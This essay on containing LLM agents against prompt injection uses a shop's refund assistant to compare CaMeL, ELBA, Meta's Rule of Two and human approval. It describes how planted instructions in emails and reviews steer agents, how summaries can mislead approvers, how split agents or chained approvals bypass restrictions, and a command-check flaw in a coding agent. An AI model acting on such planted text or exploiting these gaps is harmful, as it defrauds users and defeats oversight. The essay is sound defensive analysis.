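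Planning without seeing the data is hardest when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the planner must anticipate every window and pop-up. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to this work. Its plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do unprotected, the protected version completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% when it had five attempts at each. The design prevented attackers from adding actions, but false information on the screen could still change which of the planned actions the agent took.

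### Newer designs and a test that assumes failure

The strongest models now resist most of AgentDojo's standard attacks without added defences. Peters-Gill and colleagues split its tasks among teams of agents and found that CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, but GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. These attacks are fixed, so resisting them doesn't show that a good model no longer needs containment. Zhou and colleagues note that OpenAI's automated attacker consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

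Zhou and colleagues therefore ran a test closer to OWASP's assumption, in which they forced the part of the agent that read a planted instruction to carry it out. In their system, ELBA, the agent writes programs in a language whose rules include the security policy, and ELBA blocks any program or action that breaks the policy. Unlike CaMeL, ELBA lets the agent read some data before choosing its next step.

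| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no policy | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 42% | 71% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 37% | 76% | 42% |
| GPT 5.4 | 16% | 76% | 46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 27% | 67% | 40% |

With the policy on, no attack succeeded against any model. This is the best evidence here that containment can work even after the model has failed. The policy also reduced the share of tasks each model completed by 23 to 33 percentage points.

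Other designs reduce the number of tasks an agent completes by much less. *Sapien* (2026) describes a system that generates a separate policy for each task. It completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than an agent with no policy, and 43 instead of 45 of 80 runs on a harder benchmark. But a policy that permitted everything would lose no tasks, so a small loss is only good if the policy also forbids the right things. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) raises this problem for the whole family of designs, because their guarantees hold relative to a policy that somebody or something has to write.

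A planner can also take the policies into account from the start. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that an agent that knew the policies completed more tasks and needed less human oversight than earlier agents that were subject to the same policies but planned without knowing them.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler approach, which a team can apply with a checklist. Within a single session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

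- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not act on its own. A person, or another reliable check, must approve what it does.

The rule follows from how a typical theft works. The agent reads the attacker's text (A), collects private data (B) and sends it out (C), so removing any one property stops the theft. The shop's assistant has all three, because it reads strangers' emails, sees every customer's address and issues refunds. The table shows what the shop could do.

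| Property removed | How the shop could remove it | Attacks that lose most of their force | Functions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Customers choose from fixed menus instead of writing | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, doctored photographs | Email, photographs and unusual requests |
| B | The assistant cannot open orders or the refund system | Data theft, refund fraud | Order lookups and refunds |
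| C | The assistant drafts replies and refunds, and staff approve them | Data theft and refund fraud, if staff check carefully | Instant answers, and service when staff are away |

Meta allows an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another during a session if the switch breaks the chain. The assistant could read an email and send an acknowledgement before it can access any private data. The shop could then block it from sending anything, let it look up the order, and have it leave a draft for staff.

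### The shop's assistant under CaMeL

CaMeL suits the shop less well because it trusts the user's request. Tallam and Miller criticise this assumption even for office assistants, since an attacker can persuade an employee to paste in a harmful prompt. The shop's users are strangers, and if the planner read their emails, the fraudster could determine the plan.

The shop would have to write the trusted request itself, such as "identify the order and the complaint, then apply the refund rules". Only the quarantined model would read the email. The shop's policies could allow the assistant to open only the logged-in customer's orders, reply only to that customer's address, and refund only the original card. Customers whose old card has expired, or who want a relative copied in, would have to wait for staff.

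The shop could also cap automatic refunds. The most it could lose through them is:

maximum loss = daily cap × days until someone notices

Suppose the shop receives 200 refund requests a day, averaging $40 each. A daily cap of $1,000 covers 25 of them, and staff need almost six hours to handle the other 175 at two minutes each. If nobody notices an attack for a week, it costs at most $7,000. A cap of $4,000 reduces the staff time to three hours and 20 minutes but raises the maximum loss to $28,000.

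The next table shows what these restrictions would do to each of the shop's attackers.

| Attacker | Effect of the restrictions | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Outside fraudster | Cannot open other people's orders or redirect refunds | Take over a customer's account |
| Data thief | Sees only the records of an account they can log in to | Take over accounts one at a time |
| Dishonest customer | Limited by the cap | Win refunds with doctored photographs |
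| Patient fraud ring | Limited by the cap | Use its secret phrase for small refunds |
| Prankster | Almost none | Obtain offensive text |
| Snoop | None | Test whether a message was in the training data |
| Rival firm | None | Copy the assistant through its answers |

### When the output is the harm

The last three attackers need only the model's answers, not tools or private records. The same is true of someone who uses a jailbreak to get instructions for making a weapon. Restricting the chatbot's access to email doesn't make those instructions harmless, so the developer still needs filters or a model that refuses.

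Limiting the number of answers can help against copying. OWASP advises developers to limit how many requests one source can make in a given time, Infosecurity Magazine reports. If a rival needs 100,000 answers and the shop allows each account 1,000 a day, copying the assistant takes 100 days with one account but one day with 100 accounts. A limit helps much less against membership inference, because the attacker may need only a few queries about one message.

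Another gap is that misleading text can still reach the user. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked an agent to book one hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, as its policy allowed. AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack because the other hotel's name appeared in the answer. That measure is crude, but *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independently built systems left the same kinds of case unsolved, and treats these cases as a limit of any defence that only controls where information may go.

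At the shop, the person who approves refunds might read such text. Tallam and Miller warn that a summary can repeat a hidden instruction to a human, who may then act on it. If the assistant's summary of an email includes the false claim that a manager has already agreed to the refund, the fraudster is using the summary to attack the approval step.

### Approval by habit

Even without such tricks, people approve many requests without reading them. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read an agent's permission requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. That is a very small group, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) also found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents mishandling files. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave them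 too little information to judge it (some cases had both problems).

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful with experience, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry.

Even a careful reader can lack the information needed to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may lie outside the action itself. For example, an employee at the shop might reasonably approve a change of delivery address on Monday and a replacement for a lost parcel on Tuesday, and the two approvals together would send a free lamp to a thief.

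Approvals therefore work best when they are rare and informative. Tallam and Miller propose three tiers: low-risk reading goes ahead after a basic check, changes within the user's own files need a quick confirmation if untrusted data is involved, and payments and outgoing emails need strong approval. *Options, Not Clicks* tested requests that let users set a boundary, such as allowing email only to colleagues. Users granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with these requests as with ordinary ones. With both approaches, someone still has to decide which actions deserve attention.

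### Permissions that grow with the product

Access also tends to widen after launch. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that "always allow" options reduce fatigue by silently enlarging what the system trusts. Product teams can also widen access deliberately, since every new feature needs access to something.

The number of rules can grow faster than the number of features. If the assistant uses three data sources and can take four kinds of action, the shop has 12 combinations to permit or forbid. With five sources and seven actions, it has 35. Tallam and Miller expect large organisations to end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies, because CaMeL needs a policy for each tool. The software that enforces the rules can also fail. Zhou and colleagues cite a fault in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in March 2026. When the agent joined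 several commands, the software checked only the first against its list of forbidden commands.

A team of agents can break a restriction that each agent obeys. Suppose one of the shop's agents reads emails and looks up orders, and a second agent never sees an email but issues refunds on the first one's advice. Together they have all three of Meta's properties, though each has only two. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* extends the Rule of Two to whole teams for this reason. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that protecting every agent with CaMeL did not fully protect the team.

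### Does containment remove the choice or move it?

Containment arguably removes much of the need to choose which attacks to defend against, because one restriction can limit the damage from many of them. The refund cap works against hidden instructions, doctored photographs and a planted backdoor, so the shop doesn't have to predict which of them fraudsters will use. If they switch from one to another, the maximum loss stays the same. Containment also avoids the side effects of retraining the model. *Sapien*'s results suggest that its drawbacks can be small, and the results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 suggest that they may shrink as models improve.

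The opposing view is that the shop has only exchanged one choice for another. It no longer has to decide whether injection matters more than doctored photographs, but it must now decide whether customers can get refunds at night, change their payment card or write in their own words. The tasks an agent can no longer complete under CaMeL are often those in which it has to read something before it knows what to do, and the ability to do such tasks is a large part of why people use agents. Staff time is also limited, so the shop must still rank actions by risk to decide which ones a person should check.

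For attacks that work through tools, the evidence fits the second view better, but the new choice is easier than the original one. The shop can work out how many customers would wait for a refund and what the extra staff would cost, but it can only guess how many fraudsters will try a new trick. The original choice remains for attacks that need only the model's answers. However tightly the shop restricts refunds, it must still decide how much of its 2% allowance for wrongly blocked requests to use on stopping the prankster.
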